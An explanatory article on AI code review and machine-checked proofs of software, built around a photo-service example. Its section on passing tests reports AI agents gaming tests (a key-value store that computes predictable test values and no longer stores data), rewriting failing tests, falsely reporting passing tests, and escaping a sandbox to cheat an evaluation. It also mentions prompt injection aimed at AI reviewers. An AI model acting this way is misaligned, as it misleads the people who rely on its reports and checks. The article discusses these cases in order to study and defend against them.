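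Some apparent false alarms are real bugs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models often reject correct code, especially when the prompt asks for more detail. In the earlier results that Farrag set out to replicate, models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. The newer models Farrag tested rejected 20.3% under the same scoring. Many of the labels were wrong, partly because the test code for one set of programs defined its checks but never ran them. With corrected labels, the newer models' rejection rate was 5.9%.

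A reviewer that edits code can also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and another reviewed and rewrote them without running them. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that passed the tests rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 repaired three programs and broke 13. Both models are now out of date, so the best pairing has probably changed, but a team should still rerun every check after a reviewer edits the code.

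Human attention may matter more for the instructions that agents follow. Many projects keep these in text files such as AGENTS.md, and one careless line can affect everything an agent writes there. Compilers and ordinary tests can't check whether such a line is true or necessary. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed these files and found that 71.9% received no substantive review. When three coding agents reviewed some of the same pull requests, they raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised, and often missed false, outdated or unnecessary instructions. This measures agreement with people, so an agent got no credit for finding a different problem. Even so, the photo service should have a person read every change to its agents' instructions.

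### Why a second reviewer may add little

If one AI reviewer misses too much, a team can add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same defects. Suppose each reviewer misses a share $p$ of defects, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. This is 0 if one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same defects. The share that both miss is

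$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If a human reviewer and a machine reviewer each miss 20% of defects and their misses are independent, 4% of defects get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the share that gets past both is $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$, or 12%, three times as many.

Adding more reviewers may not help. These numbers could arise if one defect in nine is invisible to every reviewer and each reviewer independently misses 10% of the rest. Each reviewer would then miss 20% of all defects, and any two together would miss 12%.

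| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares pairs of reviewers on 30 pieces of code and writing, all produced by one model, with 150 planted errors among them. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The gain may come from the second model being a better reviewer rather than from independence, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the second model. Song also found gaps in the records of the same-model reviews, and excluded one run that may not have been genuine model output.

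Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence either. Song cites a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors.

Reviewers can also miss the same problem because they have the same information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside statement of what the code should do, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself. At the photo service, the developer's request never mentioned malicious files. Any number of models could find that the code matches the request and approve a routine that lets a tiny album fill the disk. A contract that limits the size of the output, or a test on deliberately malformed files, would give them something else to compare the code with.

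In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their agents review their own code, which suggests that many organisations have little independence of any kind in code review. However, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Of the respondents, 58% said they understood the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

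### Passing tests without doing the task

Relying on tests is risky when an agent's goal is to pass them. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one instead of looking it up.

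Krentsel and colleagues identify two gaps that made this possible. The requirements did not say that the database had to keep whatever values its users supplied, because that seemed too obvious to write down. The test conditions also differed from real use, where nobody can predict the values. Random test values would have exposed this shortcut, but a program could still hold those values only in memory, pass the tests and lose everything when the machine restarts.

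The photo service could have the same problem if its tests use the same fifty albums every time. An agent told to speed up decompression could write a program that recognises those albums and returns stored copies of the photos.

Agents can also change the tests. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, discusses an agent that rewrote a failing test and said the original was wrong. Sometimes the original test is wrong, but the agent shouldn't be the one to decide. An agent's report of a test run is not reliable evidence either. In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (Holloran, 2026), a developer describes two agents that made the same change on the same day and reported that the tests passed. Both changes failed within minutes when the project's server ran the tests.

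An agent must not be able to alter the checks on its work, whether by editing the tests, controlling the machine that runs them or changing the rule that blocks a merge. Instructions alone won't ensure this. Krentsel and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped their sandbox and broke into production systems in "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

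In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) recommends withholding some tests from the agent during development so that it can't tailor its solution to them. A team can also check the tests by deliberately breaking the code and seeing whether the tests fail. That would have exposed the checks in Farrag's benchmark that never ran.

### Whether to end mandatory human review

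Monperrus argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. He would keep it for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. For the rest, he argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. He says human review of agents' code gives only an appearance of assurance, because the code looks plausible and there is too much of it to read closely. He adds that developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, while the number of defects that only a person would catch is shrinking.

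The survey answers about partial understanding support his second argument. But weak human review doesn't show that AI review is better. Much of his evidence for that comes from SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing bugs that somebody has already described, whereas a reviewer has to find unreported bugs. He also calls agents' reviews deterministic, although the same model can give different answers to the same question.

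To reduce missed defects, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree, but this does little for defects that all of them overlook. He also accepts that no defence is complete against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI reviewer in the code. This is a serious weakness for open-source projects, where any stranger can submit a change.

Krentsel and colleagues argue for keeping people involved because people often can't state everything they want from a program until they see it do something wrong, so the written requirements are always incomplete. Someone who works at the photo service may know that strangers will upload malicious albums even if the request doesn't mention it. People don't have to read every line to apply such knowledge. They might use it better by checking the request and the contract before the agent starts, and trying the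 finished feature afterwards.

Both sides would therefore keep people in charge of requirements and high-risk changes. They disagree most about the large number of routine changes, and better evidence could settle much of that disagreement. One useful study would give people and AI reviewers the same changes, containing the same known defects, and record which defects each missed. Monperrus also calls for such a comparison, and says that until someone does it, claims on either side rest on indirect evidence. CR-Bench can't provide this comparison because it leaves out the defects that human reviewers caught before the code was merged.

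A company could also run a randomised trial. It would take changes that its automated checks had approved, send a random half of them to human reviewers, and compare the incidents that followed in the two groups. The groups would be alike to begin with, so the trial would avoid the selection problem in Meta's figures.

The trial would have to be large, because incidents are rare. Suppose one unread change in 1,000 causes an incident and human review would halve that rate. The company would need about 47,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At its peak of 25,000 reviews a day, RADAR could approve enough changes for both groups in about a week, though people would have to read half of them. The photo service, with 19 pull requests a day, would need about 20 years. Smaller companies would have to rely on results from much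 larger ones, whose code and tests may be quite different. A short trial would also miss the gradual loss of knowledge as people read less code.

If human review did halve the rate, reviewers would have to read 2,000 changes to prevent one incident. At half an hour each, that is 1,000 hours of work, which would be far too much to avoid a broken colour scheme but could be worthwhile to avoid exposing customers' private photos.

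## Proving that code meets a specification

A team that reads code changes, or runs trials on thousands of them, can only estimate how often its code will fail. But it can prove that some faults can't occur. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a person or an AI model then writes a proof that the code meets it. A computer checks the proof, so nobody has to read it.

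### How a proof differs from a test

Each run of a test covers only one input. Even a 32-byte file has $2^{256}$ possible contents, far too many to try. A proof covers all of them because it is derived from the structure of the code rather than from running it.

Keles points out that tests and proofs support different kinds of claims. A failed test shows that at least one input makes the code fail, and anyone can rerun the test. A proof supports a claim about every input, so a mistake in any of its assumptions can undermine the whole result.

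Suppose the photo service wants to be sure that compressing a file and decompressing it returns the original. Real compression formats are complicated, but a simple one called run-length encoding is enough to show how the proof works. It replaces each run of identical bytes with the byte and a count, so "aaaab" becomes $(a,4),(b,1)$. If $C$ compresses and $D$ decompresses, the specification is

$$D(C(x)) = x \quad \text{for every file } x.$$

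$C$ starts with an empty list and works through the file from the last byte to the first. If the first pair in the list is for the current byte, $C$ adds one to its count. Otherwise it puts a new pair with a count of 1 at the front. $D$ goes through the list and writes each pair's byte as many times as its count.

The proof uses induction. It shows that the statement holds for the empty file, and that if it holds for some file $x$, it also holds for $bx$, which is $x$ with one more byte $b$ at the front. Since adding bytes one at a time can produce any file, this covers every file. There are three cases:

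1. **The file is empty.** $C$ produces an empty list, and $D$ turns that back into an empty file.
2. **$C(x)$ does not begin with a pair for $b$.** $C(bx)$ is then $(b,1)$ followed by $C(x)$. $D$ writes $b$ once and then $D(C(x))$, which is $x$ by assumption, so the result is $bx$.
3. **$C(x)$ begins with $(b,n)$, followed by a list $r$.** $C(bx)$ is then $(b,n+1)$ followed by $r$. $D$ writes $b$ a total of $n+1$ times and then $D(r)$. That is one $b$ followed by $D(C(x))$, so the result is again $bx$.

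Now suppose an agent saves space by storing each count in a single byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 gives 0. The third case now needs

$$(n+1) \bmod 256 = n+1,$$

which is false when $n$ is 255. The author can't complete the proof, and the step where it gets stuck points to the bug. A file of 256 identical bytes would compress to $(b,0)$ and come back empty. Tests on fifty ordinary albums could easily miss this, because photo files are already compressed and rarely contain such long runs. The agent can fix the code by starting a new pair whenever a count reaches 255. This adds a fourth case to the proof, which works in the same way as the second.

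### Why nobody has to trust the AI

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI models write proofs and every step is checked by machine. In Lean and Rocq, two of the best known, an AI model would prove the compression theorem roughly as follows:

1. A person states the theorem, or approves a statement that the model has drafted.
2. The model proposes a step, such as using induction on the file.
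3. The proof assistant applies the step and lists what remains to be proved, together with the facts available so far. If the step is invalid, it returns an error.
4. The model continues until nothing remains.
5. The proof assistant's small kernel goes through the finished proof and accepts or rejects it.

A finished proof is data that records every step of the reasoning. Finding one may take thousands of failed attempts, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. A model that makes many mistakes therefore wastes computing time but doesn't get a false theorem accepted. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects nonsense and the agent has to try again. By contrast, nothing automatically rejects a mistaken approval from an AI code reviewer.

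People still have to trust the kernel and the statement of the theorem, and either can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug in Lean, since fixed, that let a bogus proof pass.

### Automatic solvers and interactive proofs

Lean and Rocq are interactive, meaning the author guides the proof, although both can fill in many routine steps. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, leave most of the search for a proof to an automatic solver. The programmer writes a contract for each function. The tool translates the code and contracts into logical formulas, and a solver such as Z3 tries to prove them.

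The programmer often has to help the solver, for example with a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. Suppose a decompressor uses a loop to work through a full list $\ell$. So far it has written the output $w$, and the list $r$ remains. A useful invariant is

$$w \cdot D(r) = D(\ell),$$

where the dot joins two pieces of data. At the start, $w$ is empty and $r$ is the whole list, so the invariant holds. Each repetition takes one pair from $r$ and adds its bytes to $w$, which leaves the combined result unchanged. At the end, $r$ is empty, so $w$ must equal $D(\ell)$. A solver can usually check each of these steps, but it may not come up with the invariant.

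Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that writing such hints requires a knowledge of logic that most developers lack. Dafny's developers have built a tool that uses language models to add the hints.

| | Dafny and Verus | Lean and Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the proof | Mostly an automatic solver | A person or an AI model, with some automation |
| What the author writes | The code, its contracts and hints such as loop invariants | The code, the theorem and the steps of the proof |
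| What the author sees after a failure | Which condition the solver could not prove | What remains to be proved, and the facts available |
| What people must trust | The translation into formulas and the solver | The kernel, and any translation of the code into the proof assistant's language |
| Main drawback | A small edit can break a proof that used to work | Proofs can be very long |

De Moura created both the Z3 solver and Lean. Microsoft used Z3 to find thousands of defects, according to slides from Lean (2026), but minor edits to the code broke proofs about whole programs. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic and interactive methods. He argues that interactive systems suit AI better because they show a model how each step changed the problem, whereas a solver that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives the model nothing to learn from. This overstates the difference, because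 Dafny reports which condition failed, and a model can use that to correct its code.

### A compression library in Lean

Kim Morrison's conversion of the compression library zlib, now called lean-zip, proves the same kind of theorem as the run-length example for a format in everyday use. De Moura describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean.
2. This version passed the original library's tests, which is evidence that the two behave alike.
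3. Claude stated and proved the library's main properties as theorems.
4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving that it gives the same results as the readable one.

In ordinary notation, the main theorem is

$$|d| < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, v)) = \mathrm{ok}(d)$$

for all data $d$ and every compression level $v$. The "ok" means that the decompressor reports success as well as returning the right data. Claude proved similar theorems for two related formats, raw DEFLATE and gzip.

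The limit of $2^{30}$ bytes, or one gibibyte, comes from a requirement of Lean, not from compression. Lean requires a guarantee that a function will eventually stop, and one way to provide it is to give the function "fuel", a counter that decreases at each step. Claude limited the data size to guarantee enough fuel, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover larger files.

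The fourth step could help companies whose agents keep rewriting code to make it faster. Lorica argues that proofs could speed up AI coding because an agent can try any optimisation as long as it proves that the results stay the same. The agent that made a key-value store six times as fast by no longer storing the data would have failed this check, because it couldn't have proved that the store returns whatever its users save.

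Testing has since supported the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes a fuzzing experiment in which 105 million runs on generated inputs found no memory errors in the library's own code. The experiment did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

### What proofs used to cost

Few companies attempted proofs like these before AI could write them. The best-known proof is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Kleppmann gives its size in 2009 as 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a day of work for each line of code. At that rate, a decompression routine of 2,000 lines would take about 1,000 working days.

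Other projects cost less but were still expensive. For CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct, the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. For most software, fixing bugs was cheaper than proving there were none, particularly for developers, because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

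The original seL4 proof was about C code, so users also had to trust the compiler. microkerneldude's *sel4 on risc v verified to binary code* (2021) describes how seL4's developers removed the need for that trust by showing that what they had proved about the C code also holds for the compiled program.

### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a study that works directly on compiled code. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on vast numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each library already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass these inputs to it.

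The researchers converted these fuzz tests into specifications automatically. A fuzz test can find that a program did not crash on the inputs tried, whereas the corresponding specification requires that it never crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code).

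Claude then wrote proofs in Rocq about the libraries' machine instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor with a relatively simple instruction set. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed data into a library. They are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They also work for existing C libraries without anyone having to rewrite the code in another language.

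OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) both put the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. Keles puts it at a billion, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the individual proofs. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, and 239 proofs of that length would total 143 million lines.

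These figures also show that AI has not made proofs shorter. The 600,000 lines come to about 33 per machine instruction, while seL4 needed 23 per line of C, which usually compiles to several instructions. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read all 180 million lines.

While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. Proof attempts find such bugs because the author has to deal with every case, including those that random inputs almost never reach. The run-length proof got stuck at a count of 255 for the same reason.

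Claude also proved two results beyond the absence of crashes. One is that the version of zlib in the Linux kernel meets RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format. This result is closer to what the photo service needs than lean-zip's main theorem, because the service's albums come from other people's software. A published format defines which files are valid and what they contain, whichever program made them.

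In the other result, Claude used Rust to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a subset of Python. It then used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. That description could be wrong, so comparing the interpreter with CPython itself is a useful check. The two gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. OpenNET attributes the roughly 850 differences to known edge cases.

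The no-crash proofs have several limits:

- They apply only to the entry points that the fuzz tests use, so a function that no test calls could still crash.
- They don't cover faults caused by several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), by dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) or by faulty hardware.
- They describe programs compiled for RISC-V with a small C library called musl. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a larger C library, glibc.
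- They don't require correct results. A decompressor that returned the wrong photo without crashing would pass.

The third limit means the photo service can't apply a proof about a RISC-V program to its own artifact, `a93f`, if its servers use x86 processors. The service can still benefit from the bug fixes, since its version comes from the same source code.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close that gap. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began in mid-September 2026 and six weeks later published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program that includes glibc. Including glibc makes the proof considerably harder. For example, one function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version of musl and 316 in the glibc version,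 with 45 jumps.

The proof covers only single-threaded programs without dynamic linking. It assumes one processor model, among other conditions, and allows the program to crash during start-up. These restrictions are significant, but the project had been running for only six weeks.

### One specification for many programs

The library study could cover so many programs because "never crashes" means much the same for all of them. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies a similar idea to translating code between languages. It uses a specification generator, a program that produces the specification for a given task. People review the generator once instead of reviewing a specification for every program.

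Translation suits this approach because the original program already determines what the new one should do. The generator can require the translation to behave the same way, so nobody has to write down the program's purpose. The same applies when an agent reorganises code or makes it faster.

To test the method, Theorem had AI models translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on proving things about programs, from Rocq to Lean. For each one:

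1. The generator produced a theorem saying that a correct translation must be equivalent to the original.
2. A model wrote the Lean version.
3. Another program converted the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions were in the same language.
4. The model proved that the two were equivalent.
5. A grader confirmed that the proof was valid, that the theorem was the original one and that the model had not added unsupported assumptions.

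The generator counts two statements as equivalent only if their parts correspond, because one standard definition makes any two true statements equivalent. Under that definition alone, "True" would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler was correct.

Models translated and verified 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without human help. Six very difficult statements blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that verifying all the translations by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years, which makes the process more than 350 times as fast.

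The 350-fold figure compares 15 measured hours with an estimated time for work that nobody did. It also leaves out computing costs and the time people spent building the generator. That time matters less if they can reuse the generator on many projects, but a company that wants to translate only one program would see a much smaller gain.

The models also needed the work split into small pieces. They never succeeded in translating a statement together with more than nine others on which it depended. Theorem solved this by giving the model the earlier, verified translations, so that it had to translate only one new statement at a time. The proofs came to about 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of original Rocq, or about 36 lines for each line translated.

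Theorem suggests that much new software could use the same approach, because many new features are variations on existing ones. The approach is harder to apply to the photo service's album upload. The old program never accepted compressed albums, so its behavior doesn't show what should happen when a tiny album expands to fill the disk. A faithful translation would also preserve any bugs in the original.

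### Using failed proofs to correct code

Someone has to write the requirements for a new feature. In June 2026, Wei, Zhu and colleagues presented FORGE, a system that generates Java code from written requirements and uses formal tools to find mistakes in it. It is meant for safety-critical software, such as vehicle controllers, where certification standards call for evidence that each requirement has been met.

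An AI model writes the Java code, and ordinary programs extract simplified formal models from it. Three tools then check different properties. Dafny checks individual functions against their contracts. FDR4 checks the behaviour of the whole system, for example whether it can reach a deadlock, where every part is waiting for another. Isabelle also checks for deadlocks, and checks that required conditions hold in every state. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the AI model, which corrects the code and tries again.

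Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. They ran the system five times on each, and all 15 runs ended with code that passed every check. All 30 attempts to write the code in a single pass failed. When the researchers gave the model compiler errors but not the results of the formal checks, every run failed, so the gain didn't come simply from more attempts.

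The programs were only about 220 to 620 lines long, and FORGE accepts only a restricted form of Java. The proofs are about models extracted from the code, so people have to trust the programs that extract them. Developers never have to read these formal models, which makes the system easier to use but makes them unlikely to notice if a model misrepresents the code. The researchers also wrote the detailed requirements themselves, including 81 for the chemical detector. A company would have to write its own before FORGE could help.

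Benchmark scores for verified code look much worse than these results. Wei and colleagues cite CLEVER, in which language models solved about one of 161 problems from start to finish in Lean, and DafnyComp, where the success rate fell by 92% when a proof had to cover several functions that call each other. These scores come from older models, and the library study suggests that they greatly understate what current models can do.

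In the library study and *lf-lean*, programs generated the specifications from existing tests or code. *lf-lean* also gave models verified results to build on, which avoids much of the difficulty that DafnyComp measures. Success on these tasks therefore doesn't show that a model can take a short request, work out what the photo service's new feature should do, and prove that its code does it.

### What suits proof and what resists it

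Proof works best when people can state a requirement precisely and don't expect it to change. Memory safety is the clearest example, because the rule against reading or writing outside a program's own data is the same for every program. Parsers, which turn a file or message into data a program can use, often have a published format that serves as the specification. Access rules are also suitable, as Cedar's proofs show, because questions such as "can anyone outside this album's group open it?" have definite answers.

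Cryptography has precise mathematical definitions, and small mistakes in it can be disastrous. De Moura's example is code that takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key by timing the code. Ordinary tests would miss this because every output is correct, but a proof that no branch in the code depends on the key would rule it out.

In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, a private messaging service, down to the machine instructions. The agents wrote more than three million lines of proof in Lean. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging rather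 than all of Signal's library.

Verification can sometimes start before any code exists. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on a blockchain whose rules require accounts to keep some money in reserve. The team began verifying the design while it was still only a document, and found a bug in the rules. It later proved that the C++ function that applies the rules matches the verified model. If no written specification exists, de Moura suggests using a slow program that is simple enough to be obviously correct as the specification, and proving that the fast version always gives the same answer.

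Logic bugs are harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as violations of the unwritten rules for how software should behave. For example, the photo service might send each user's album to the wrong person without crashing or accessing memory it shouldn't. A proof could rule out this error, but only after someone had thought to write the rule down.

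Usability is almost impossible to prove. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what an engine must do, but they have no formula for a comfortable seat. The photo service's developers could prove that the upload button always responds within a second, but they would still have to watch people use the page to learn whether they can find the button.

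Proofs can also become obsolete when requirements change. A proof that the service accepts only one album format is useless once the service has to accept a second. AI makes the new proof easier to write, but someone still has to decide what the new rule should be. For a feature that changes every week, the team may spend more time revising specifications than it saves by avoiding bugs.

### Kleppmann's prediction a year later

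In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He expected verification to become much cheaper and AI-written code to increase the need for it. Models could already write proofs, but an expert still had to guide them. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an experienced user described acting as Claude's "project manager". Kleppmann thought the process might become fully automatic within a few years.

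His prediction about cost has held up. Within eleven months, AI agents had written proofs about compiled code in 123 libraries and about the core of Signal's encryption, on a scale that human experts could not have matched in that time. *lf-lean* still needed people for six difficult statements out of 1,276, so some expert work remains.

Keles considers formal verification already mainstream, citing a sharp rise in the number of start-ups and interest from the people who lead several popular coding tools. This shows that the idea has spread among people who build AI tools, but it is little evidence about ordinary development teams. Most of the large projects so far have come from AI companies and verification specialists, who chose software that suited the method.

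Kleppmann also hoped that developers would stop looking at AI-generated code, much as they no longer look at the machine code that compilers produce. This has not happened widely. Most respondents to LeadDev's survey said developers still reviewed AI-generated code by hand.

He expected the main technical challenge to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that it has, though they work for a company that sells help with writing specifications. They discuss how the leader of Anthropic's Claude Code team asked a model to write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They accept that the bugs were real, because describing code precisely forces its author to examine every assumption. But those fixes don't show that the remaining code is correct,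 and the model itself had chosen what "correct" meant.

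## Auditing a machine-checked proof

A proof assistant can confirm that code meets a specification even if one AI model wrote the code, the specification and the proof. It can't show that the specification was the right one, and the proof assistant itself may have bugs. Anyone who wants to rely on such a proof therefore has to audit it. In November 2026, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a number theorist, set out four questions to ask. They apply to software too, which needs a fifth:

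1. Does the formal statement mean what people intended?
2. Does the project build from clean sources, inside a sandbox?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement, and which axioms does it use?
4. Do independent kernels accept the proof?
5. Does the program described in the proof match the one that runs?

### Reading the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, that version is false. Lean still accepts the statement, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile, but nobody could prove it.

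Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI models that translate mathematics into Lean. The test included a deliberately wrong step, which claimed that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). One model's translation made $x$ a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the wrong step became provable. An auditor can catch this by asking for one example that meets the theorem's assumptions.

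A specification can also be true and useful but too weak. The run-length theorem required only that $D(C(x)) = x$ for every file $x$. If an agent writes a compressor and a decompressor that both leave every file unchanged, the theorem holds. The proof takes one line and every kernel would accept it, but the program doesn't compress anything.

The missing requirement is about size. One that works for run-length encoding is that no two neighbouring pairs in $C(x)$ have the same byte. This forces "aaaab" to become $(a,4),(b,1)$ and rules out writing a separate pair for each letter. Requiring $C(x)$ to be shorter than $x$ for every file would be impossible to satisfy. There are $2^n$ files of $n$ bits but only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones, so two files would have to share a compressed form and could not both be restored.

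The photo service needs a different addition. In a later version of lean-zip's theorem, shown in slides from Lean, the caller chooses a maximum output size $m$:

$$|d| \le m \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, v), m) = \mathrm{ok}(d).$$

A decompressor that ignored $m$ would still satisfy this. To stop a tiny album from expanding without limit, the service also needs a theorem about every file $z$, including malicious ones:

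$$\mathrm{decompress}(z, m) = \mathrm{ok}(d) \;\Rightarrow\; |d| \le m.$$

Even this would allow a routine that fills the disk and then reports an error, so the specification should also limit the space the routine uses while it runs.

A formal statement can be correct but cover less than people assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

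Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, using the Xena questions. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

A valid formal proof doesn't show that the written explanation accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compare OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with its Lean version, and conclude that the two arguments don't correspond. The Lean theorem can still be correct. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but an expert can still check a particular statement. For software, this means auditing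 the formal specification itself rather than the design document that describes it.

### Building the project and checking its axioms

Next, the auditor compiles the project from its published source. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so the Xena author first put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, in case the AI-written code deleted files. The author's computer then ran out of memory. Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the build succeeded.

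That was a real check, but the company whose work was being examined supplied the machine. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, had a more independent test. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.

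The auditor also has to record which versions of Lean and its libraries the build used. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest Lean. The libraries could also be altered copies. To rule this out, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) compared 8,322 compiled files from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, with the official copies, and every byte matched.

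A successful build can still rest on something nobody proved. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and an agent that can't prove a theorem could declare it, or something that implies it, as an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which lets an author leave a proof unfinished. One command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which include the axiom of choice.

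This list can change even when the proof has not. Under a newer version of Lean, the axiom of choice appeared in the lists for eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems, because the proofs of some basic facts in Lean's own library had changed. A release gate should therefore compare the list with an approved set of axioms, not with the previous release's list.

An auditor can't rely on how the main theorem looks on screen, since a project can redefine the names and symbols in it. The tool Comparator solves this by comparing the theorem with one in a separate, trusted file. For the Riemann proof, the community wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's project proves exactly that statement.

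### A bug in the kernel

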